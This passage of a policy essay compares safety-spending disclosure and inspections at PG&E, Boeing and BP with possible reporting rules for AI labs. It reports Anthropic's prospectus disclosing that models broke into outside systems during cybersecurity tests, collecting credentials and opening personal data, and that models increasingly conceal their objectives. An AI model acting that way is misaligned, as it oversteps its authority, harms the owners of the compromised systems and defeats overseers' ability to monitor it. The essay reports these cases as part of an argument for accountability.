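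Most of this information was already public on a government website, so if safety improved after companies started repeating it in their financial reports, the improvement could hardly be due to new information. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to mines whose owners don't, before and after the rule.

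Citations and injuries fell at the mines covered by the rule, relative to the others. In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, Karen Woody, who teaches business law, reports that citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Her figures come from a working version of the study that covered 151 mine owners. The mines covered by the rule also became less productive.

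An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, measured how investors reacted. When a company announced an imminent-danger order, its value fell by an average of 0.39%, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion, even though the information was already public. The researchers concluded that investors had become more aware of safety and that managers had responded.

Another possible explanation is that, because Massey was a listed company, other listed owners came under particular pressure after the disaster, regardless of any new disclosure requirement. Even so, the comparison between mines is better evidence than there is for most arguments for disclosure, and the size of the effect is encouraging.

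Because of the rule, Item 4 of the standard form for American annual reports is "Mine Safety Disclosures". Companies with no mines, including Boeing and Alphabet, write that it doesn't apply. The form has had an item for cybersecurity since 2023 but has none for AI safety.

The cybersecurity rules won't fill the gap. They require a listed company to announce a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material, but they only count breaches that endanger the company's own systems or data. If a lab's model broke into somebody else's computers, the lab might not have to tell its investors, even if the victim had to tell its own.

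### OpenAI's leaked accounts

In June 2026, the technology writer Ed Zitron published extracts from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which the private company had not planned to release, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The *Financial Times* had verified the figures.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
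| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Published figures for OpenAI's net loss differ because the company reorganised in 2025. A change in the value of investors' convertible stakes added a non-cash charge of $41.55 billion. Including that charge and some smaller items, the total loss was $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned part of that to other owners of the business, leaving $38.53 billion, the figure most headlines used. The operating loss is a better guide to what running the company cost.

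In the table, sales and marketing grew fivefold while research grew about two and a half times, so OpenAI was shifting its spending towards selling. But research spending rose by more than $11 billion, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the safety teams got a larger or smaller share of it. Zitron also found that $10.59 billion of the research line went to Microsoft, probably to rent computing power for training models. Safety researchers need computing power too, so their costs may be split between that payment and OpenAI's payroll.

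If OpenAI had cut its safety work by $50 million in 2025, the loss would have been drastic for a research team, since that sum could pay 100 people $500,000 each. Yet it would have been only about 0.15% of OpenAI's total costs and 0.26% of its research spending, or about one day's worth of research.

It would also fall below the usual thresholds for materiality. Half a percent of OpenAI's revenue is $65 million, and 1% is $131 million. The same percentages of total costs are $170 million and $340 million. Auditors often search for errors using a lower figure, perhaps half the threshold, so a very cautious auditor might notice an unexplained $50 million. But once OpenAI explained that it had closed a safety team, the auditor would be satisfied, because the accounts would be correct.

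In 1999, the SEC's staff warned companies not to judge whether a misstatement is material by its percentage size alone. A small misstatement can be material if, for example, it hides an unlawful payment or a missed forecast. An investor might well consider the closure of a safety team important, especially at a company whose main danger is a catastrophic accident.

However, a company doesn't have to announce every important fact. In a 2024 case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, the Supreme Court confirmed that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone, unless it made something the company said misleading. Investors could therefore sue a lab that boasted to them about its growing safety team and then secretly closed it, but they might not be able to if the lab had never mentioned the team.

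### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

A prospectus has to describe the main risks of buying the shares, so it is a better place than the accounts to look for safety trouble. Its accounts are audited, but neither the auditor nor the regulator vouches for the risk section. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Investors can still sue if the prospectus misleads them.

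Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section has about 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to avoid oversight. It had publicly announced break-ins by its models before the prospectus.

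Anthropic also acknowledged pressure, telling investors that its success depends on building the best models and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the company's admission that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also says its ability to measure its models' behaviour "may decline" because models have become better at concealing their objectives.

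No boss at Boeing wrote anything so alarming to shareholders before the MAX crashed. But lawyers have a reason to list every danger, because if one of them happens, the company can say it warned investors. An outsider reading 93 pages of possible disasters can't easily tell which ones worry the staff most, or whether the company is more worried than last year. Changes in the company's level of worry should be easier to judge once Anthropic has published several annual reports and readers can compare the wording.

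Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the labs, makes nearly the opposite complaint to the newspapers. His close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played the danger down. In his view, the company mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly, treated most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary engineering, and understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had reason to sound like a normal company.

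Mills lists $750 billion of computing commitments among the most striking disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus, but no figure for safety spending. The rules for a prospectus did not require Anthropic to give one. A reader who learns that safety measures may fall behind would want to know how much the company spends on them and whether that spending is rising as fast as the rest of the budget.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the harms in Anthropic's prospectus appear as possible costs to the company (*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, 2026). Harm to other people counts only if it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders' profits, and Chakravorti wants it to publish a second document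 about risks to everyone else.

SpaceX filed its prospectus on 20 May 2026. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) summarises its warnings about AI regulation. SpaceX named the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as sources of risk for xAI, along with its chatbot, Grok. Chakravorti criticises this perspective, which treats a safety law as a danger to the company. The warnings do at least show that SpaceX expected all three laws to matter to xAI.

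SpaceX's financial figures are less helpful because they don't show what xAI spends on testing Grok. The company reports a single AI segment, which combines xAI with advertising and subscriptions on the social network X. The segment brought in 17% of the group's revenue in 2025 and lost about $6.4 billion. AI is using cash from the profitable satellite-internet business, which is a sign of financial pressure.

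SpaceX did, however, tell investors that it spent about $3 billion in 2025 developing Starship, its largest rocket, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. So a company can report one kind of research separately when it thinks investors care.

### How far a listing narrows the gap

Stock-market listing has helped outsiders most with Anthropic. The company must now publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and its managers face lawsuits if they mislead investors. Its first annual report as a listed company is due by the end of March 2027. An auditor won't have to report on its internal controls until the following year, since American rules give newly listed companies extra time.

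A cut at Anthropic would also be slightly easier to notice than one at OpenAI. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion. A $50 million cut would be under 3% of that profit. This is still below the 5% rule, but it could be enough for the company to meet an earnings target it would otherwise have narrowly missed, the situation Caskey and Ozel studied.

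Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't do much if they notice safety being cut. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects the majority of the board. This protects Anthropic from investors who want safety cut to raise profits, but investors who want more information about safety can't force the founders to provide it.

SpaceX now reports regularly, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the three months to the end of September. Outsiders learned much less about xAI from SpaceX's listing than they learned about Anthropic from Anthropic's. The older listings of Alphabet and Meta also reveal little about Google DeepMind or Meta's AI unit. In 2023, Alphabet moved Google DeepMind's costs into a catch-all category called "Alphabet-level activities". Outsiders can't count on seeing OpenAI's figures for 2026 until it publishes its prospectus.

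Two recent accounting rules may help a little. One makes companies disclose, for each part of the business, any significant expense that they regularly report to their chief decision-maker. If a lab's chief executive received a monthly total for safety spending, and it was large enough, investors might be entitled to see it. The other rule applies to annual reports from 2027 and makes companies split their main cost lines into pay, depreciation and a few other types. Readers will then know how much of Anthropic's research budget goes on staff, but not what the staff work on.

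To show whether a lab was cutting safety, the accounts would need a note defining safety work and giving the amount spent on it, with the previous year's figure on the same basis. The note should also give the computing power used for safety work. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI, and even a reader with the leaked accounts couldn't check whether it kept that promise. An auditor could check such a note fairly easily, since matching costs to a definition is ordinary audit work.

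Writing the definition would be harder. Training a model to refuse to help with a bomb is clearly safety work, but training it to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A lab that wanted to look generous could count both as safety work. Power would expect staff to learn to relabel projects so that the total rises. A fixed definition shared by all the labs would limit this relabeling.

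Safety spending can also fall for good reasons. If Anthropic's models take over more of its safety research, the same tests may cost less next year. Investors would therefore want to see safety results beside the budget. The mine-safety rule could be a model, since it requires owners to report violations and injuries instead of what they spent on prevention.

An AI version could require each listed lab to report every time its models gain unauthorised access to outside systems, and every official finding against it. The reports of unauthorised access would depend on what the lab noticed and admitted. For official findings, mine owners copy their figures from government inspectors, who by law visit every underground mine at least four times a year. Nobody inspects AI labs that way, so for now much of the form would be blank.

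## Rate cases: comparing promised safety spending with actual spending

PG&E's accounts were unlikely to show what it spent on looking after a single pipeline. Its rate cases were a more promising source, because a utility that wants to charge more has to explain how it will use the money.

### How a rate case works

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets most of PG&E's prices. CPUC (2026) describes the general rate case as its primary review of a utility's spending plan. PG&E's current case covers 2023 through 2026.

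The utility first forecasts its costs for each type of work, such as replacing old poles or inspecting pipelines. Working papers describe individual projects, and the utility's witnesses defend the figures in sworn testimony. A commissioner lists the issues to be covered early in the case. CPUC (2025) warns participants that the commission can't later settle an issue missing from that list.

Other groups can join the case, including TURN, the Utility Reform Network, which campaigns for customers, and the Public Advocates Office, which represents customers from inside the commission. They send the utility written questions and file testimony, often arguing for smaller sums. They can also cross-examine the utility's witnesses, as another guide from CPUC (2025) explains. A judge then drafts a decision, the parties comment on it, and the commissioners vote.

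The decision determines how much the utility can collect from customers, but it usually doesn't oblige the utility to spend each dollar as forecast. If the commission allows $100 million for a job and the utility spends $80 million, shareholders generally keep the other $20 million. If the job costs $120 million, they generally bear the extra. This rewards a utility for finding cheaper ways to work, but also for leaving work undone. For some types of work, the commission therefore uses balancing accounts, which can return unspent money to customers or let the utility recover extra costs later.

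Rate cases exist to stop monopolies from overcharging, and the safety information is a by-product. Airlines can buy from Airbus instead of Boeing, so no official has to approve Boeing's costs and Boeing never has to file a plan. The process also gives a utility an unusual reason to be frank about hazards, because its request for money for a new pipe is stronger if it explains how dangerous the old one is.

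### The work PG&E didn't do on Line 132

In 2007, the CPUC approved $5 million to replace a high-risk section of Line 132, the PG&E pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in September 2010. The section was north of the blast site. PG&E never did the work, and in 2010 it asked for another $5 million for the same job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds for safety went to utility execs' pay instead, PUC president says* (2015).

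TURN released the working papers six days after the explosion. PG&E ranked the section among its 100 riskiest and called the risk of failure there "unacceptably high", according to a news report reposted by Energy Pipeline News (2010).

The delay was a warning sign, but a limited one. The $5 million job wouldn't have prevented the explosion, because the pipe burst at a different section, where a weld had been defective since 1956. An outsider could have noticed the delay beforehand only by comparing working papers from two rate cases and spotting the same job in both.

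Even the regulator didn't have the actual spending figures readily available. In December 2010, three months after the explosion, one of its managers emailed PG&E to ask which projects had received the $5 million. The manager also asked for five years of figures on actual pipeline safety spending by the end of the day (Kahlon (2010), in *Line 132*).

PG&E said it had spent the money on other work. Cherry and Horner (2010) summarised the figures for 2006 to 2009 in *L132 Expenditures in last GT&S Rate Case*. PG&E had skipped 33 projects forecast to cost $126 million in total, and had spent $178 million on 48 projects that weren't in the forecast. In 2009, when it was supposed to finish the Line 132 job, it spent $13.3 million on pipeline reliability, against a forecast of $10.4 million. Marre (2010), in *Line 132*, similarly told the CPUC that unplanned pipeline-reliability work over the four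 years had cost $5.5 million more than the forecast for the work PG&E skipped.

So PG&E could overspend on a category while skipping one of the riskiest jobs in it. That may have been sensible, since engineers should move money when they discover something more urgent. But PG&E's records didn't identify which project had replaced the work on Line 132, so no outsider could judge whether the choice was good.

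### What the Overland audit found

The CPUC hired Overland Consulting, a firm specialising in utility regulation, to compare authorised and actual spending on PG&E's gas transmission business. The results became public in January 2012. Nalder (2012) reported in *PG&E Diverted Safety Money for Profits, Bonuses* that PG&E had diverted more than $100 million over 15 years.

The audit's project manager later corrected some of the figures after criticism from PG&E's expert. These are the revised totals from Harpster (2012), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*:

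| PG&E gas transmission and storage, $ million | Authorised | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | 1,021.0 | 981.1 | −39.9 |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | 1,733.1 | 1,616.5 | −116.7 |
| Revenue, 1999–2010 | 5,286.2 | 5,530.3 | +244.0 |

The two spending shortfalls total about $157 million, or 6% of what the CPUC had authorised. The business's return on shareholders' money averaged 14.3% a year from 1999 to 2010, although the CPUC never authorised a return above 11.4%. Overland calculated that PG&E had collected $435 million more than it needed to earn the authorised return, so it could have done all the authorised work and still made a generous profit.

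PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, disputed this spending shortfall and calculated that PG&E had overspent by $19 million on operations and maintenance and $262 million on capital projects. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, the consultancy's summary of its own work for the same investigation, also reports that PG&E spent at least as much as the CPUC had authorised.

The experts agreed on how much PG&E had spent on capital projects but disagreed about how much the regulator had authorised. The first settlement covering these years listed prices for each service but gave no total for the business, so both sides had to reconstruct the authorised amount from old working papers.

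In 2009, for example, PG&E spent $200.3 million on capital projects. Overland estimated that the CPUC had authorised $250.0 million, which would mean PG&E underspent by $49.7 million. O'Loughlin estimated that it had authorised $158.2 million, which would mean PG&E overspent by $42.1 million. Two professionals with access to the working papers differed by about $92 million over a single year, so an ordinary customer had little hope of working out whether PG&E had spent less than authorised.

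Harpster's case was stronger on some of these points. O'Loughlin had counted $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion as ordinary operating costs, and without it his $19 million of excess spending becomes a small shortfall. Still, the size of the underspending is uncertain. The excess revenue is much more certain, because O'Loughlin's own estimate of $479.5 million was higher than Overland's.

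PG&E's internal budget papers are better evidence that it was cutting safety work. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), now the Public Advocates Office, quoted them in a legal brief. PG&E had spent $19.8 million on gas maintenance projects in 2009 and budgeted $13.1 million for 2010, a cut of a third. Its planners warned that less maintenance on gas compressors would lead to more unexpected breakdowns, and used the phrase "run to failure".

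PG&E had also switched some pipelines from inspection by a device sent through the pipe to a cheaper method that looks for external corrosion. According to the brief, PG&E now admitted that an internal inspection of Line 132 would have revealed its defects. This admission links the savings to the explosion much more directly than any spending total does. The advocates wanted shareholders to pay for repairs, so they had reason to pick the most damaging passages. But the words were PG&E's own, and the company offered no testimony in response to the part of the audit that quoted them.

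Before the explosion, outsiders could learn from PG&E's plans that it had postponed work on a dangerous section of pipe, but they couldn't see a reliable comparison of authorised and actual spending, or the budget papers that explained the cuts. In 2011, the CPUC said that PG&E had spent $183 million less than authorised on replacing pipelines between 1987 and 1999, and that it didn't know where the money had gone, according to International Business Times' *PG&E $183 million of unspent funds approved for pipeline fixes*.

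Michael Picker, the CPUC's president, told state senators in 2015 that PG&E had in some cases diverted safety money to executive pay. PG&E replied that it had spent more on gas safety than its regulators provided. The company pools the money it collects from customers, so it is hard to prove that a particular dollar went to executive pay instead of safety work. In a second audit, of PG&E's local gas network, Overland couldn't say exactly how the company had spent the money (KPBS (2013)).

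### Spending accountability reports

California responded by making the comparison routine. A 2016 safety plan required CPUC staff to report on how PG&E had spent the safety money approved in its 2014 rate case. Utilities now file a Risk Spending Accountability Report every year, and the staff review it.

For each programme related to safety, reliability or maintenance, the utility lists what the CPUC authorised and what it spent. Where it can, it also gives the amount of work planned and completed. It has to explain any running cost that differs from the authorised sum by more than $10 million, or by more than both $5 million and 20%. The dollar thresholds double for capital projects. All these thresholds are far smaller than the sums an auditor of PG&E's accounts would normally treat as material.

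PG&E filed its report for 2024 in July 2025. CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) found that the company had spent $15.8 billion, about 15% more than authorised. It also found that PG&E had spent $159 million (27%) less than authorised on operating and maintaining its gas transmission and storage system, which the company-wide total does not show.

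The Public Advocates Office used the figures to warn about power lines. PG&E had underspent by $101 million over five years on replacing old overhead wires before they failed. In 2024 alone, it overspent by about $220 million on its emergency replacement programme, which includes wires that had already failed. The advocates argued that neglecting the planned work had caused some of the emergencies. The data can't prove that, since storms and higher prices also raise emergency costs, but the advocates had used a public record to identify a specific danger while there was still time to act on it.

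A company can also overspend its budget and do less work than planned. PG&E spent $252.2 million on another programme for worn overhead equipment, 74% more than the authorised $144.9 million. Each job cost $14,149, when the CPUC had allowed $7,415. Dividing the spending by the cost per job suggests that PG&E did about 17,800 jobs, compared with roughly 19,500 authorised.

Underspending is just as ambiguous. A utility that planned to replace 100 miles of pipe may spend less than it forecast because it worked efficiently or because it replaced only 80 miles. It may also have asked for more than it expected to need, so that ordinary work would later look efficient. The amount of work completed helps to tell these cases apart, but some departments at PG&E, including nuclear generation, don't report it.

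The comparison also depends on whether actual spending is measured against the company's budget or the amount the regulator authorised. In 2017, PG&E spent $1.2 billion on gas transmission and storage after budgeting $1.5 billion, yet described the spending as in line with approved levels. That description could be accurate, because the budget and the authorised amount are different figures.

The new reports haven't fully solved the problem that divided Overland and O'Loughlin. The 2024 report still relies on "imputed" authorised costs, meaning PG&E has to work some of them out. In *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026), Ava Community Energy, a public agency that supplies electricity over PG&E's wires, calls on the CPUC to publish approved spending in a consistent table. It also complains that the CPUC doesn't regularly audit whether utilities spend money as authorised.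 In September 2026, the commission opened a proceeding to make rate cases more transparent.

The reports also don't cover high-voltage transmission lines, because a federal agency, not the CPUC, sets the rates for those lines. The Camp Fire of 2018 started at one of them, so even perfect reporting on California's rate cases would have left out the equipment that failed.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

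No regulator approves an AI lab's budget, so outsiders have no authorised figure to compare with its spending. The closest thing is a safety pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this effort 20% of the computing power (mostly time on specialised chips) it had secured by then, spread over four years.

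The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. They also said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

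One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. OpenAI later told US senators that the promise covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on that reading OpenAI could still claim to be on course.

The wording also makes the promise smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have promised safety research 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2026, those 5 units would be 1% of that year's total. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power.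 A reader can't tell whether that breaks the promise without knowing which total the percentage refers to.

Kahn's sources are still good evidence that OpenAI kept the team short of resources, since several people independently described the same refusals. But they spoke anonymously, and outsiders had no record to check their accounts against. PG&E's critics, by contrast, had a forecast, a named section of pipe and a regulator who could demand the budget papers.

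Information about safety resources has stayed just as informal since then. Fortune (2024) relied on a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, for its account of how many safety researchers had left OpenAI. When Altman explained in August 2026 why OpenAI was slowing its training of new models, he said it had "shifted a lot of compute" (Mowshowitz), which isn't an amount anyone can check.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. But such a target doesn't help outsiders much unless labs also publish what they spend, which SB 53 doesn't require.

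Computing power would be easier to check than most spending. A large computing cluster logs which team ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. An auditor could total the hours for safety projects and check a sample of those jobs to see whether they were safety work. Cloud suppliers such as Microsoft could confirm how much computing power a lab had bought in total, though not how the lab used it. Payroll records could confirm the number of safety staff.

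### A minimal version for AI labs

Outsiders would learn more from a note on safety spending in a lab's accounts if they could compare it with a plan. At the start of each year, a lab would publish the computing time, staff and money it planned to devote to safety, alongside its totals for all research, and name the main projects. A year later, it would publish the actual figures beside the original plan, explain any large difference, and list the projects it had finished, postponed or dropped. It couldn't revise the plan to match what it had done.

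Such a plan might promise 40 million chip-hours, 150 staff and twelve named projects. If the lab then reported 25 million chip-hours, 140 staff and seven finished projects, outsiders would know which shortfalls to ask about. The lab would have to explain them, and it might have a good reason, such as finding a way to run the same tests with fewer chip-hours.

A lab would be tempted to set a low forecast, because it could avoid embarrassment that way and would gain nothing from a high one. PG&E, by contrast, could collect more money by forecasting more work. Comparing labs with each other would help to expose low forecasts, if they all defined safety work the same way.

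Supporters of mandatory checks, such as Brundage, would probably want an auditor with access to computing logs and internal budget papers. The San Bruno case strengthens their argument, because the most revealing evidence came from documents PG&E had never meant to publish.

Those who favour disclosure first, including Bommasani and Ziosi, should find this proposal easy to accept because it costs little and doesn't force labs to use a safety test that may turn out to be useless. After a few years, researchers could also check whether labs that cut safety spending later had more incidents.

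Power would doubt that we can learn much about danger from spending, even if labs did not relabel other projects as safety work. PG&E's 2024 report gives some support to this view. The company spent $2.1 billion more than authorised that year, but an independent monitor found that it was replacing only about half the miles of overhead wire needed to keep the system safe.

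## Inspections and audits: who gets inside and what the public learns

PG&E's monitor could count miles of wire because the company had to open its records. Inspectors can find problems that don't show up in a budget, such as a missing bolt or a test that nobody ran. But outsiders benefit only if the inspector has access, is independent of the company, and publishes the findings.

### Boeing staff who checked for the regulator

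Airlines can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, and FAA inspectors have the legal power to enter Boeing's factories. But the agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work. Since 2009, Boeing has run a unit of its own employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

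Outsiders could have known that the FAA's supervision of delegated work was weak. In October 2015, the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the FAA had no effective way to decide how many staff it needed for this supervision, and wasn't concentrating on the riskiest parts of the work. One manufacturer was approving about 90% of the design decisions on its own aircraft. The findings were public three years before the Lion Air crash, but they weren't specific to the 737 MAX or its software.

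The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the details afterwards, in its September 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the new flight-control software activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who replied perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

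In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had already sent pilots emergency instructions, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing a year later, after the second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

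There is a case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than a government inspector could, and the FAA delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. In 2020, Congress kept the system but made the FAA approve individual members of the unit and banned managers from interfering with them.

In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. It publicly reported multiple quality-control failures but gave no figures. *The New York Times* obtained an internal presentation showing that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits, or 37%, and Spirit had failed 7 of 13. Mechanics at Spirit had used a hotel key card to check a door seal. The figures included the total number of audits, but readers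 had no earlier audit of the same kind to compare them with.

Later reviews criticised the FAA as well as Boeing. In October 2024, the Inspector General concluded that the agency's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems weren't effective. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed the missing bolts on Boeing's poor training and supervision of factory workers. It added that FAA inspectors had failed to spot repeated problems with how Boeing recorded the removal of parts.

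The ban on interference may not have worked either. In September 2025, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the Alaska Airlines accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had judged that it did not meet the standards.

### BP's two regulators

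The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, can enter a refinery, with a warrant if the owner refuses. Its inspectors had visited the Texas City refinery after accidents and complaints but, according to the Chemical Safety Board, had never made a comprehensive planned inspection of process safety there. Between 1995 and 2005, OSHA made only nine such inspections nationwide, none at a refinery. It chose which workplaces to inspect largely by their injury rates, which Hopkins considered a poor guide to the risk of explosions.

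After the 2005 explosion, OSHA fined BP about $21 million, and the company agreed to make repairs. When inspectors returned in 2009, they cited 270 failures to fix known hazards and 439 new wilful violations. On 30 October 2009, less than six months before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, OSHA proposed a record fine of $87.4 million and announced it to the press.

In May 2010, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, used OSHA data to compare refineries. It found that two BP refineries, Texas City and one in Ohio, accounted for 97% of the most flagrant violations inspectors had found in the industry over three years. The comparison was harsh on BP because OSHA had gone back to Texas City specifically to look for unfinished repairs. Even allowing for that, outsiders had good reason to think BP managed explosion risk badly.

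The offshore regulator had a much better opinion of the company. Inspectors from the Minerals Management Service (MMS) could board a rig without notice and were supposed to visit the Deepwater Horizon every month. The Associated Press found that they had missed at least 16 of these visits since 2005. They reported no violations on their last visit, on 1 April 2010. The agency praised the rig as a model of safety in 2009, and BP was a finalist for one of its safety awards when the well blew out.

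One reason was that MMS also collected billions of dollars a year from the companies it inspected, which gave it a reason to favor more drilling. Another was that its inspectors mostly checked equipment against a list. No federal rule then required the pressure test that the crew misread, so an inspector could have passed every item on the list on the day of the blowout.

The best public warning about BP therefore came from OSHA, which had no authority over the well. OSHA had shown that BP left known hazards in place even after 15 deaths. Its citations did not concern drilling, but they were relevant to how BP might run a rig. An investor who relied only on the offshore regulator would have been reassured.

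### PG&E's inspectors and its paperwork

The CPUC's inspectors could visit PG&E's pipelines and examine its files, but the files were unreliable. PG&E's records described the section of Line 132 that burst in San Bruno as seamless pipe, but it had a badly welded seam. The NTSB found in 2011 that the CPUC had failed to notice weaknesses in PG&E's programme for identifying dangerous pipe.

Attention then turned to gas, but the Camp Fire started at an electric transmission tower, where a worn hook nearly a century old broke and dropped a live wire. CPUC investigators found that PG&E hadn't sent anyone up the tower to inspect it since at least 2001.

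| Regulator and company | Who did the checking | What outsiders could read before the second disaster |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, Boeing | Largely Boeing employees | General criticism of delegation, but not the estimate of more crashes |
| OSHA, BP refineries | Government inspectors | Hundreds of serious violations and a record fine |
| MMS, BP offshore | Government inspectors whose agency earned money from drilling | Few violations and praise for the rig |
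| CPUC, PG&E | State inspectors, relying heavily on PG&E's records | Severe criticism of gas pipelines, little about old transmission towers |

All four regulators had the legal right to enter, so that right can't explain why they performed so differently. OSHA's return to Texas City was useful because government employees checked for specific hazards they had already identified and then published the results.

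### Evidence that inspections work

These cases all ended in disaster, so they can't show how many accidents inspectors prevented. Randomly chosen inspections provide better evidence, and California's workplace regulator chose some of its inspections this way within hazardous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) mat

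ches 409 workplaces that the regulator inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar, eligible ones that it happened not to choose.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. Because the inspected workplaces were chosen at random, it is unlikely that they were improving anyway.

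The study measured everyday injuries, which are common enough to count, but it couldn't have measured an effect on disasters. If each of the 409 workplaces had a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, the group would have only about two explosions in five years, too few to detect a 9.4% reduction. So the study is strong evidence that inspectors make ordinary workplaces safer, but only weak evidence that they do the same for refineries, aircraft designs or AI models.

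Matthew Johnson, one of the three researchers, later studied what happens when a regulator publishes its findings. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had usually behaved much alike, but only those above it were likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares what other employers did after penalties just above the cutoff with what they did after penalties just below it.

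After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations and also fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need another 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seemed to worry mainly about how their own workers would react.

That mechanism could be powerful in AI, where labs compete for a small number of researchers who can easily change jobs. But the few leading labs already follow each other's troubles closely, so an official announcement might add less than it did among local factories.

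### Who can enter an AI lab

As of December 2026, no American law gives government inspectors a general right to enter an AI lab and test its models. The main American tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both rely on agreements with the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the American center in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. They agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

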